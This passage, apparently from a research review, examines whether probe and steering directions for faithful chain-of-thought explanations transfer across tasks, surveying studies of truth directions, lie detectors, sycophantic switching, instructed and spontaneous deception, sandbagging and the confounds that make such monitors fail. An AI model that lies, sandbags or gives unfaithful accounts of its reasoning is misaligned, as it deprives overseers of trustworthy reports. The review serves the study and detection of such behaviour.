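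The control questions are a bigger concern. Steering changed nearly half of the answers it should have left alone, a higher rate than on the honesty questions. A general push toward "yes" or "no" could cause this. It would also produce the intended changes if honesty favored that same answer in most of the dilemmas.

The effect of steering is unclear in the white-lie dilemma, which Clark used to illustrate steering on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model recommended the lie at every setting. The log-odds of "yes" were 0.625 without steering, 1.000 when Clark steered toward dishonesty and 1.125 when Clark steered toward honesty, so steering toward honesty made the lie slightly more likely. This single example can't overturn an average, but it isn't the smooth, ordered change that the paper describes.

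Clark also didn't measure how well the method works on prompts like those in training. Training doesn't determine which sign of α means "honest", so Clark used a small validation set to decide. If that set came from the dilemmas, the method used some data from the task it was supposed to transfer to.

Clark didn't score any explanations, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of faithfulness. A model can recommend a white lie and still be faithful if it accurately gives its reasons. Steering toward honest choices could produce unfaithful explanations. For example, a steered model may refuse to lie and explain that lying damages trust, without mentioning that the steering changed its verdict.

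### When a persona drives the decision

A direction that predicts ethical decisions may represent the role a model is playing. In *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*, Petrova and Burden studied models that recommended harmful products when instructed to maximize profit. In their chains of thought, the models appeared to weigh safety against profit. In Gemma-3-12B, the researchers traced the answer to a "persona axis" in the residual stream at layer 19 of 48. Three ways of constructing the axis gave the same direction, and the mechanism also appeared in four other models of similar size.

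According to Petrova and Burden, the persona alone accounted for most of the answer, and the reasoning expressed the values in the prompt without redirecting the decision. They argue that this isn't deception. However, swapping the content of the chain of thought changed outcomes about two-thirds as much as swapping the system prompt. The written reasoning therefore influenced outcomes considerably, even if it misleadingly suggested that the decision was still open. Petrova and Burden have published only a summary so far, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

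The finding suggests that persona could be a confound in ethical tasks. If the unfaithful examples come from profit-maximizing prompts and the faithful ones from neutral prompts, the direction could track the persona rather than faithfulness, much as it could track whether the verdict is correct in fact-checking. Comparing faithful and unfaithful explanations under the same persona would reduce this risk.

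### The moral questions in MMLU

Existing steering experiments may already contain a little direct evidence. MMLU's 57 subjects include Moral Disputes, Moral Scenarios and Business Ethics, which together make up a little under 10% of its test questions. If Nguyen and colleagues' MMLU sample includes these three, their results could be split by subject.

The split would probably contain too few moral questions to support a firm conclusion. If the sample reflects the whole benchmark, about 15 of the 160 test questions would be moral. If mentions were gained and lost at the same rates as for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU overall, the 95% margin of error on 15 questions would be about 25 percentage points, nearly as large as the 26-point effect.

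A new run on all of MMLU's roughly 1,300 moral questions would be much more informative. Gemma-3 12B would be a good model to use because steering worked on it for exam questions, while its explanations misled predictors on Moral Machines. The MMLU questions have answer keys, and many ask only whether an action is clearly wrong. Success on them would show that steering works on moral subject matter, but dilemmas like the white lie would still need a separate test.

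## Is there a general honesty direction that a faithfulness direction could track?

A general honesty direction may exist, but the evidence comes from true and false statements rather than from explanations. Language models have directions that separate true from false claims on many subjects, including simple moral judgments. Probes for these directions mostly fail to detect when a model replaces its own answer with an expert's, which is the behavior that many faithfulness tests provoke. Even a perfect honesty detector could miss an unfaithful explanation, because a model that doesn't represent what caused its answer can explain it wrongly without contradicting anything it represents as true.

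### The hypothesis and what it predicts

The general-honesty hypothesis is that one representation is active whenever a model misreports the world, its beliefs or its reasons. A model could misreport the world by saying that Paris is in Italy, its beliefs by saying "I think it's D" when its own working gave B, and its reasons by saying it calculated an answer that it took from a professor. For the representation to be active, the statement has to conflict with something the model represents, because the model's internal state can't reflect an error it has no information about.

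In symbols, the activation at some layer is

h = u − c·m·g

where m is 1 for a misreport and 0 otherwise, g is the shared direction, c is how far a misreport moves the activation, and u is everything else. The difference of means between faithful and unfaithful explanations is then cg plus whatever else differs between the two groups on that task.

If the hypothesis is right, a detector for g should work on all three kinds of misreport, whichever kind it was trained on. Removing g from the activations should make all three harder to detect. The detector should flag a model as dishonest when it gets the right answer from a hint and invents a derivation, even though the answer is true. Steering a model toward honest choices, as AntiPaSTO does, should also make its explanations more faithful.

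Failed transfer between two tasks would be evidence against the hypothesis but would not refute it, because the other differences between the groups may be much larger than cg. A direction fitted to one task may then contain little of the shared part.

### True and false statements separate linearly

The search for an honesty direction grew out of work on truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements, such as that a city is in a particular country. In the larger models, the activations for true and false statements separated clearly along the main directions of variation. Copying activations from a prompt saying that Toronto is in Canada into one saying that Chicago is in Canada also made the model more likely to call the second statement true.

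But the direction that separated true statements from false ones wasn't always the same for different sets of statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they were the same. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models, and early layers, may represent something simpler than truth, such as close association. Paris and France are closely associated, so a direction for association would mark both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

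Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers, it worked on both. Probes generalized much worse when judging a statement required several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Checking an explanation against the computation behind an answer is probably closer to the counting task than to recalling a fact.

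*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model would represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that tracks whether a text is reliable can better predict the rest of it. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

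This mechanism gives a model no obvious reason to develop a representation of faithful explanation. Human writing contains many clues about whether its author is reliable, but no record of the computation inside the model reading it. Later training on the model's own outputs could create such a representation, but probably only if the reward depended on something related to faithfulness.

Researchers disagree about how general truth directions are. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on more than 40 datasets and concluded that one boundary between correct and incorrect outputs may work everywhere. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most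 pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and that transfer succeeded only between similar probes.

A direction that transfers well can still be a mediocre detector when few false positives are allowed. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted to statements about cities and translations had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements across 15 models. At a threshold allowing 1% false positives, its median true-positive rate was only 0.50.

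### The Truthfulness Spectrum study

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides are partly right, because a model can contain general and specific truth directions at the same time. They tested probes on five types of truth.

| Type | Example of a true claim |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
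| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", said of telling a jury the correct information |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four types, half of them false. The ethical data are 4,000 short items from ETHICS, the benchmark that Kim and Flanigan used.

Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and math questions from MMLU and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding an expert user's biography and preferred answer, and counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user prefers the answer the model already gave. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as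 the lie because the user expects a false one. Three existing benchmarks cover insider trading, role-played lying and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers averaged the activations over the model's response and fitted a logistic probe at layer 33. They chose this layer because probes transferred well between the truth types there, so the transfer scores are somewhat inflated.

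| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from the same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Types of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Types of truth | About 0.28 |

Transfer between empirical and ethical statements also worked. Ying and colleagues describe transfer among all five truth types as effective and plot every pair in a heat map, but the only pair of truth types whose score they write out is definitional to empirical, at 0.99. The ethical transfers may not reach that score. When the researchers later summarize which types transfer well, they list every type except ethical, and several of their further analyses leave out the ethical data.

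The ethical result is still impressive because a probe can't succeed just by recognizing similar wording. The empirical examples are facts that the model states, while the ethical ones are verdicts on something the user did. However, the ethical items are clear-cut cases with conventional answers, so they don't show that a truth direction would mean anything for a dilemma like the white lie to a boss, where people disagree about the right verdict.

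### Sycophantic lies and planted cues

The probes' failure on sycophantic lying matters more for faithfulness than their successes do. One of the invented experts is a Stanford physics professor, much like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' main cue. Switches that Nguyen and colleagues would count as hidden cue use are lies by Ying and colleagues' definition. If probes for ordinary truth score only 0.55 on these switches, we have little reason to expect them to detect the unfaithful explanations that follow.

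It is less clear that the switches are lies. Llama-3.3-70B switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it was unsure or its first answer was wrong. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may have some awareness of its own correctness. But a sincere, uncertain reasoner would respond to an expert's advice in the same way. If the professor changed the model's belief, an honesty detector should not flag the switch, and an AUROC near 0.5 would be the right result.

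A probe trained on sycophancy scores above 0.95 on new examples, but it could be detecting the user's disagreement rather than an internal representation of lying. The user disagreed with the model's first answer in every lie and agreed with it in every honest example. Adding cases where the model kept its answer when the user disagreed would separate these explanations.

A different problem with the expectation-inverted data is that true statements are labeled as lies when the model is pretending to be dishonest, even though it is still asserting what it believes. The scores are still informative, because a probe that tracked literal truth would rank almost every pair backwards and score close to 0, while one that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1. The actual score of about 0.55 fits neither, which suggests that the instruction to play a dishonest person altered what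 the truth probes were reading.

The separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods seems to come partly from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the four non-ethical truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In Qwen models, the score dropped only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily, so the effect depends on the method. If the effect holds, a direction that covers several kinds of misreport in one version of a model may cover fewer in a later version.

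### What joint training and geometry show

A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that general truth directions exist. They are right in the sense that one direction can separate true from false in all these domains, but the domains may still represent truth differently. Suppose true claims in one domain sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while in another domain they sit at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) separates true from false perfectly in both domains, but a probe trained on only one domain could not separate them in the other.

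The geometric analysis asks when one probe can replace another. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension alike, even though the activations vary along fewer than 200 of their 8,192 dimensions. The Mahalanobis version weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Weighting by Σ can make a large difference. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.80. If the test data have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine is 0.83, because the data vary much less in the dimension on which the probes disagree.

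Mahalanobis similarity predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosines. This sounds like a discovery about truth, but most of it follows from how linear classifiers work. If the classes form bell-shaped clouds with covariance Σ, the best probe for task B is w_B = Σ⁻¹v_B, where v_B is the difference of means. The distance between the two classes on B, measured in standard deviations of probe A's score, is then

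d(A→B) = w_Aᵀ v_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) = cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) × d(B→B)

So the Mahalanobis cosine is the fraction of the local probe's separation that a transferred probe keeps. Ying and colleagues found the same tight relationship in simulated data, without a language model. Calculating the cosine also requires a probe fitted to labeled examples from task B, and those examples are enough to test the transfer directly.

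The result weakens the argument that near-zero cosines between probes prove separate truth representations, but it can't explain the negative cosine between two of NeuroFaith's faithfulness vectors. Those vectors are differences of class means, so the gap between the new task's class means along v_A is v_A · v_B, which has the same sign as the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. The next four, all perpendicular to it and to each other, still worked across domains, so no single direction holds all the general information about truth. After they removed the general directions, probes trained on one domain still worked there but fell to near chance on the others.

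When the researchers instead erased the information that predicted one truth type, the probes for other types stayed accurate on their own type but stopped transferring to some of the types they had transferred to before. The researchers' model of these overlaps gives the most weight to directions shared by three to six truth types. Ethical, definitional and logical truth share one such direction, but empirical truth does not.

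The general direction worked poorly for steering. On about a thousand factual questions, the researchers measured the ratio of the probability Llama-8B assigned to the right answer to the probability it assigned to a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised the log of this ratio by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These are changes of about 5% and 7% in the odds, too small to alter many answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, in which case it could be useful for monitoring without much affecting what the model writes.

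### One direction, several or a spectrum

The three positions predict different things about a faithfulness direction built from planted cues, if faithfulness behaves like truth.

| Position | Best evidence | Prediction for other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One general direction | Probes transfer between types of truth | The direction works, though it may need varied training data |
| Separate directions for each task | Many probes fail on new tasks | The direction fails until someone refits it |
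| A spectrum | Transfer fails selectively after erasure | The direction works on some tasks, and only testing shows which |

Studies of lying also point to partial overlap. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography detected its lies about science and history perfectly. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the paper says the probe may have learned the surface structure of the lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told unprompted. Probes trained on unprompted lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly, but probes trained on instructed lies were worse at detecting unprompted ones. For steering, directions from instructed lies transferred better.

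Angdembay and colleagues' probes on explanations fit this pattern, since the one trained on instructed rationalizations did worse than the one trained on hints. Instructed examples seem to be poor training data for detecting what models do unprompted, although they are easy to produce in large numbers.

The spectrum position fits these results best, partly because it is compatible with almost any mixture of successful and failed transfers. It allows for a faithfulness direction to transfer to fact-checking, but gives no basis for predicting whether it will.

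### Truth is not faithful explanation

Suppose one direction separated true from false claims in both empirical and ethical matters. In the white-lie dilemma, a model that switched its answer because of a professor might explain that the family's security matters more than a small lie. A truth probe could score how acceptable that judgment is, but it would give the same score to a model that had decided for this reason, because the text and the verdict are the same in both cases.

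In the unfaithful case, the implied claim that family security decided the matter is false. That is an empirical claim about the model, so a truth direction could detect it in principle. To do so, the direction would have to extend from claims about the world to claims about the model's own computation, and the model would have to represent what actually decided its answer. None of the five truth types contains statements a model makes about itself.

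### The confabulation argument

Confabulation means giving a false account while sincerely believing it, as people with certain kinds of brain damage do when they explain their own actions. If a model's unfaithful explanations are often confabulated, they might not activate an honesty representation. Such a representation would respond to a conflict between what the model says and what it represents as true. If the model has no accurate representation of why it gave its answer, a false explanation doesn't create that conflict.

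Two results are what you would expect if models write whatever reasons plausibly support an answer, without access to a record of what caused it. GPT-5.2 broke its own principle in the trolley problem, and Mayne and colleagues found that another model's explanation was almost as useful to predictors as the model's own.

Other cases are harder to explain as ignorance. Kim and Flanigan's models sometimes reasoned to the right answer and then gave the one they had been nudged toward, so their own text contradicted their final answer. Activations may also contain information about a cue's influence that the model doesn't use when it explains itself, and it is unclear whether that would count as knowing the cause.

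Models could also have a general direction for making things up, with or without intent to mislead. The resemblance between NeuroFaith's faithfulness directions and the absence of hallucination is some evidence for this. Such a direction might transfer between tasks where unfaithful explanations contain invented facts, but it would miss explanations that give true and sensible reasons but leave out the one that mattered.

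The confabulation argument also limits how well an honesty detector could do. Suppose a share p of unfaithful explanations are lies and the rest are confabulated. A perfect honesty detector would rank every lie correctly against a faithful explanation but could only guess about the confabulated ones, so

AUROC = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + p/2

If 23% of unfaithful explanations were lies, the honesty detector would score about 0.615, almost the same as Angdembay and colleagues' hint probe on Llama's wrong answers. A probe that weakly tracked some confound could get the same score, but the two would differ at a strict threshold. If 1% of faithful explanations were wrongly flagged, the honesty detector would catch about 24% of the unfaithful ones, while a weak probe whose scores form two overlapping bell curves would catch about 3%.

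## How could transfer be accidental?

Transfer is accidental when a direction works on a second task because the two tasks share something other than faithfulness. Similar wording, correct answers, an early decision about the answer or a shared judge could each be responsible. With steering, a vector can also seem to transfer because almost any vector would change the model's output in the new setting. Even a modest confound can produce scores like those researchers have reported.

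### A worked example

Suppose that on task A, faithful and unfaithful explanations differ by 1 along both a faithfulness axis and a confounding axis, such as length. Each axis has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means is then v = (1, 1), which gives faithfulness and length equal weight.

AUROC depends on how far apart the two classes' average scores are, measured in standard deviations of the score. Statisticians call this distance d′. If the class averages on a task differ by δ, then

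d′ = (v · δ) / |v|

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two noisy scores, one from each class.

On task A, δ is (1, 1), so d′ = 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 and AUROC = Φ(1) = 0.84. If task B shares only the difference in length, δ is (0, 1), so d′ ≈ 0.71 and AUROC = Φ(0.5) = 0.69. The direction would appear to transfer partially, even though nothing about faithfulness carried over. Balancing length on task B would lower the AUROC to 0.50.

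| How the classes differ on task B | AUROC of the direction from task A |
|---|---|
| Length only | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.69 |
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Length only, in the opposite direction | 0.31 |
| Faithfulness, with length in the opposite direction | 0.50 |

The first two rows have the same score, so a transfer score alone can't distinguish a shared confound from shared faithfulness. The last row shows the opposite error, in which a confound hides a real shared component.

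If the confound were twice as large on both tasks, the direction v would score 0.94 on A and 0.90 on B. Angdembay and colleagues' hint probe scored 0.616 on wrong answers, and v would need a confound that differs by only about 0.6 standard deviations on the new task to match that.

### Features of the text

Length, hedging and mention of a hint are all visible in the text. If a probe relies on one of them, a simple text measure, such as word count or whether "professor" appears, should predict the labels about as well as the probe does on both tasks. The probe should also score worse when tested only on explanations that match on that feature.

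The best evidence that probes do this comes from lie detection. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-plays. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, which looks like excellent transfer.

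von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested these probes and others on Llama-3.3-70B. They asked factual questions, such as whether the Moon landing was staged, under an ordinary assistant prompt and under prompts for 15 personas who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. At first, every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt.

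They also tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. In one example, the instruction is to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The table shows how well each probe ranked true answers above false ones.

| What the probe's training data contrasted | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | True answers break the format |
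|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-plays | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive instructions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, including cases where the prompt demands the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

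The fourth probe had almost 130,000 training responses and hardly changed when the prompts became identical, but it ranked nearly every pair backwards on the formatting test. Passing a check for one confound is therefore weak evidence that a probe will pass checks for others. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe themselves and designed its training data to remove these confounds, so its perfect score on the formatting test is less informative than its improvement on the persona data.

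These are lie detectors, and the persona results depend on defining a lie as anything that contradicts the model's usual answer, though a model playing a flat-earther arguably isn't lying. The formatting test doesn't have this problem, and compliance is a plausible confound in experiments with cues. A model is going along with the prompt when it adopts an answer the prompt attributes to a professor, but not when it resists. A probe that detects going along with suggestions could work across many cued tasks and fail on tasks without a suggestion.

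Prompt wording also matters in other work on deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of instruction prompt. They think the prompts capture deceptive intent, but the probes could also be learning the style each prompt produces. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) warns of this confound in its own data. Training on varied styles helped its probes generalize, but the paper notes that they may only have learned more robust signs of which prompt was in use.

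A change of domain can also remove whatever a probe relied on. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) tested probes for eight kinds of model behavior. Deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain of the data changed.

### Correctness and confidence

A direction that tracks correct answers instead of faithful explanations can still transfer between tasks where unfaithful explanations tend to accompany wrong answers, as in fact-checking with misleading cues. Such a direction would detect unfaithfulness well on a mixture of right and wrong answers, but would perform at chance when tested on only right answers or only wrong ones.

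Correctness can also point in opposite directions on two tasks. On FaithCoT-Bench, unfaithful traces are more often wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the cued option is always wrong, and their rates imply that traces choosing it mention the cue more often than other traces do. On GPQA, the rates of mention before steering are roughly:

| Model | Traces that chose the cued option | Other traces |
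|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 54% | 42% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 52% | 35% |

A direction built from these labels would therefore probably associate "faithful" with wrong answers. If correctness made up much of that direction, its AUROC on FaithCoT-Bench could fall below 0.5, even if the direction also contained some information about faithfulness.

Confidence is harder to separate from honesty, because a model may be less certain when it says something it doesn't represent as true. *Rift* measures how much of a model's activity lies outside its eight strongest directions, a quantity that rises when the model lies. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sincere mistakes raised it too, from 0.176 for honest answers to 0.208. In a 7-billion-parameter model, lies averaged 0.279 and mistakes 0.227, so the overlap was smaller. A probe that measures uncertainty would wrongly flag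 candid answers to hard questions and miss confident rationalizations.

### An answer fixed before the reasoning starts

A probe may also detect which answer the model has already chosen. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with five small Gemma and Qwen models on questions with two possible answers. It used a difference-of-means probe on the residual stream at the last token before the chain of thought to predict the eventual answer.

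| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is a statement about sports plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 |

Written reasoning generally helped accuracy most on the logic task, so the models probably worked out more of those answers as they wrote. The high scores on social acceptability matter for ethical reasoning because the verdict was available before the model gave any reasons.

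If a professor always calls acceptable actions unacceptable, a direction built from those cues will contain a strong "acceptable" component. The direction could then transfer to a fact-checking task where a professor calls true claims false, because both tasks contrast approval with rejection. Cox and colleagues found that their directions represented concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels, which makes such transfer more plausible.

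Reversing the cue on the second task would show whether the probe detects only the verdict. If the professor endorsed false claims instead, such a probe's AUROC would fall from, say, 0.90 to 0.10. The probe would also work before the first word of the explanation, but that alone wouldn't prove it was detecting the answer, because a model could conceivably already represent an intention to hide something.

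A probe could also transfer because it detects how firmly the model has decided, whatever the answer is. Cox and colleagues didn't build a probe for this, but such a probe could resemble a faithfulness probe, since a model that has already decided may write reasons that don't affect its answer. It would wrongly flag as unfaithful a model that immediately recalls a fact and truthfully says so.

The early answer can still change. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model.

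The early direction also affects the answer. Cox and colleagues say in a conference abstract that steering along it flips over 50% of answers. A model reduced to guessing between two options would also flip about half, so the comparison with random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the probe direction, is stronger evidence. The effect of the random vectors generally leveled off near 50%, and the probe direction flipped more answers for every model and task.

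In one case, steering made a model reject its correct answer about Lionel Messi and claim that he is a basketball player. A faithfulness vector with an answer component could similarly change the verdict and lead the model to invent reasons for the new one. Nguyen and colleagues' steering probably doesn't work this way, since Gemma-3 12B chose the cued option about as often with steering as without it. Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried, so the effect may be weaker in such models.

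### A shared template or judge

Transfer can be accidental when two tasks differ in subject but share the prompt that produces the unfaithful examples. *Rift* reports perfect transfer between subjects, but every lie came from the same role-play template. When *Rift* applied a probe to lies from other model families, the mean AUROC was 0.933. Changing the format of the lie prompts as well lowered it to 0.821. This removed about a quarter of the performance above chance, which suggests that the template contributed to the higher score but didn't produce all of it.

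Transfer in cue experiments could be accidental in the same way. A probe trained on exam questions might work on moral dilemmas when both mention a Stanford professor, but fail when the dilemma contains a different kind of influence.

Transfer can also occur because the same judge labels both tasks and its mistakes enter both sets of labels. Judges like Young's disagree even about overall faithfulness rates. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Claude Sonnet classified 69.7% of the traces as faithful, compared with 74.4% for keywords alone and 82.6% for keywords combined with language models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the methods differed by as much as 30.6 percentage points. Sonnet gave the higher rate for two models, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't reconcile the methods.

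Some errors come from how much the judge reads. Young gave the Sonnet judge at most 8,000 characters of each chain of thought and removed the middle of longer ones. The judge sees only half of a 16,000-character trace, so it could easily miss a mention of the hint. Long traces are then more likely to be labeled "unfaithful", and a probe trained on these labels could learn length. Such a probe would transfer to any task that used the same judge with the same limit. Relabeling the second task with a different judge would lower the probe's score, even though the explanations and activations stayed the same.

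### A layer or sign chosen on test data

A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best one can find transfer where there is none. When a probe has no information, its AUROC still varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Nguyen and colleagues tested the professor cue on GPQA with 139 questions, split fairly evenly between traces that mention the cue and traces that don't. The standard error is about 0.05. Gemma-3 12B has 48 layers, and the best of 48 independent, uninformative probes would score about 0.61 on average. The best layer in the experiment also scored 0.61.

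This exaggerates the problem because neighboring layers contain similar information and don't give 48 independent chances. With the equivalent of 10 independent layers, the expected best score would be 0.58. Still, the detection result for this cue could be mostly luck. If so, the score would fall on new questions, and the best layer would vary between similar settings, as it did on GPQA.

Transfer can depend on the choice of layer even when it isn't due to luck. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* trained probes on prompts for instructed lies and tested them on responses containing unprompted ones. Accuracy was 50% at layers 20 and 25, 64% at layer 30, 87% at layer 35 and 85% at layer 40. The similar results at layers 35 and 40 suggest that the transfer is real. But probes trained and tested on responses with instructed lies had perfect accuracy at all five layers, so accuracy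 on instructed lies might not have shown which layers would transfer.

Choosing the sign after seeing the results causes a related error, because reversing the sign turns an AUROC of 0.20 into 0.80. One of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues retested contrasts the answers "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?". Its developers had reversed the intuitive sign because that worked better in their experiments. On the persona data, its AUROC was 0.196 with different prompts and 0.655 with the same prompt, so neither sign works in both cases. A researcher who chose the sign separately for each dataset would report 0.804 and 0.655, and the probe would seem to transfer.

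### Accidental transfer in steering

Any of these confounds can enter a steering vector. In a small exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a software engineer built a vector by contrasting an "honest mechanic" with a car salesman told to present a car's flaws as features. Subtracting the salesman direction made the model's writing drier and closer to the facts in the prompt, even on other subjects. Adding it produced melodramatic sales talk and eventually nonsense, but little of the subtle misdirection the engineer wanted. The vector seems to have captured a persuasive style more than dishonesty.

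This is weak evidence because the vector came from five descriptions of car flaws, the experimenter judged the outputs by eye, and most runs used random sampling without a fixed seed. A random vector of the same length didn't have the same effect, but testing only one isn't enough to rule out a general reaction to disturbance.

Steering can also make a model mention the cue whether or not it used it, as seems to have happened on GPQA. Nguyen and colleagues' "generic" vector could have this effect because they optimized it to make the model resolve to consider the hints in the problem, which is different from disclosing what decided the answer. Such a vector could transfer to any prompt that contains a hint. Mentions would then rise by a similar amount in traces that used the cue and traces that didn't, and the model might also mention irrelevant remarks. In an ordinary fact-check with no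 hint, the steered model would have no hint to mention.

Some of the extra mentions may come from damaged responses, because the judge counted a mention even if the response was looping or incoherent. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, steering increased the share of damaged responses by 4 or 5 percentage points with every cue. That increase is close to or larger than the net gain in acknowledgment for every cue except the insider tip. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many of the new mentions came from damaged responses.

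The other explanation is that the new setting responds to many different perturbations. Suppose the effect of vector v in setting E is

effect = r(E) × q(v)

where r(E) is how responsive the setting is and q(v) is how good the vector is. If q is about the same for every vector, the effect of a transferred vector will depend entirely on the new setting. This is the pattern in Nguyen and colleagues' correlations, and it would also explain why nearly perpendicular vectors had similar effects. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built on MMLU and BBH raised acknowledgment on GPQA despite doing almost nothing on their own question sets. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these vectors often capture a useful feature even when it has no effect at home. But a vector that captured nothing in particular could produce the same result if GPQA were easy to disturb.

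Steering raised the log-odds that Gemma-3 12B would mention the professor by about 1.6 on MMLU and 0.3 on GPQA. Before steering, the model mentioned the professor about as often on MMLU as on GPQA, and both rates had plenty of room to rise. These starting rates don't support the simple explanation that the model was already closer to mentioning the professor on MMLU. Something else about the questions, or the choice of layer, must make MMLU more responsive.

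Model size gives a reason to doubt the perturbation explanation. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, random vectors changed smaller models' answers more readily than larger models'. If Nguyen and colleagues' vectors were just disturbing the model, steering should have worked best on Gemma-3 4B, but it worked reliably only on Gemma-3 12B. The comparison is imperfect because Cox and colleagues measured changed answers, in different models and at different steering strengths, and a disturbance that changes answers might not add mentions of a cue. It still makes generic perturbation a less likely explanation for the large effect on MMLU than for the small ones on GPQA.

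## What would a convincing transfer test have to show?

A convincing test would show that a direction learned on exam questions can, without refitting, both detect unfaithful explanations in fact-checking and ethical reasoning and make them more faithful. The faithfulness labels would have to reflect what caused each answer, and the controls would have to rule out confounds and the general effects of steering. No existing study comes close to meeting all these requirements. The experiment is feasible, though, because about 1,250 test items per task would be enough for the main comparisons.

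### Why a direction has to pass both tests

A direction can be good for reading and poor for steering, or the reverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, showed this with a family of directions that runs from something like a probe to the difference of means:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here v is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to a probe, and a very large λ gives the difference of means.

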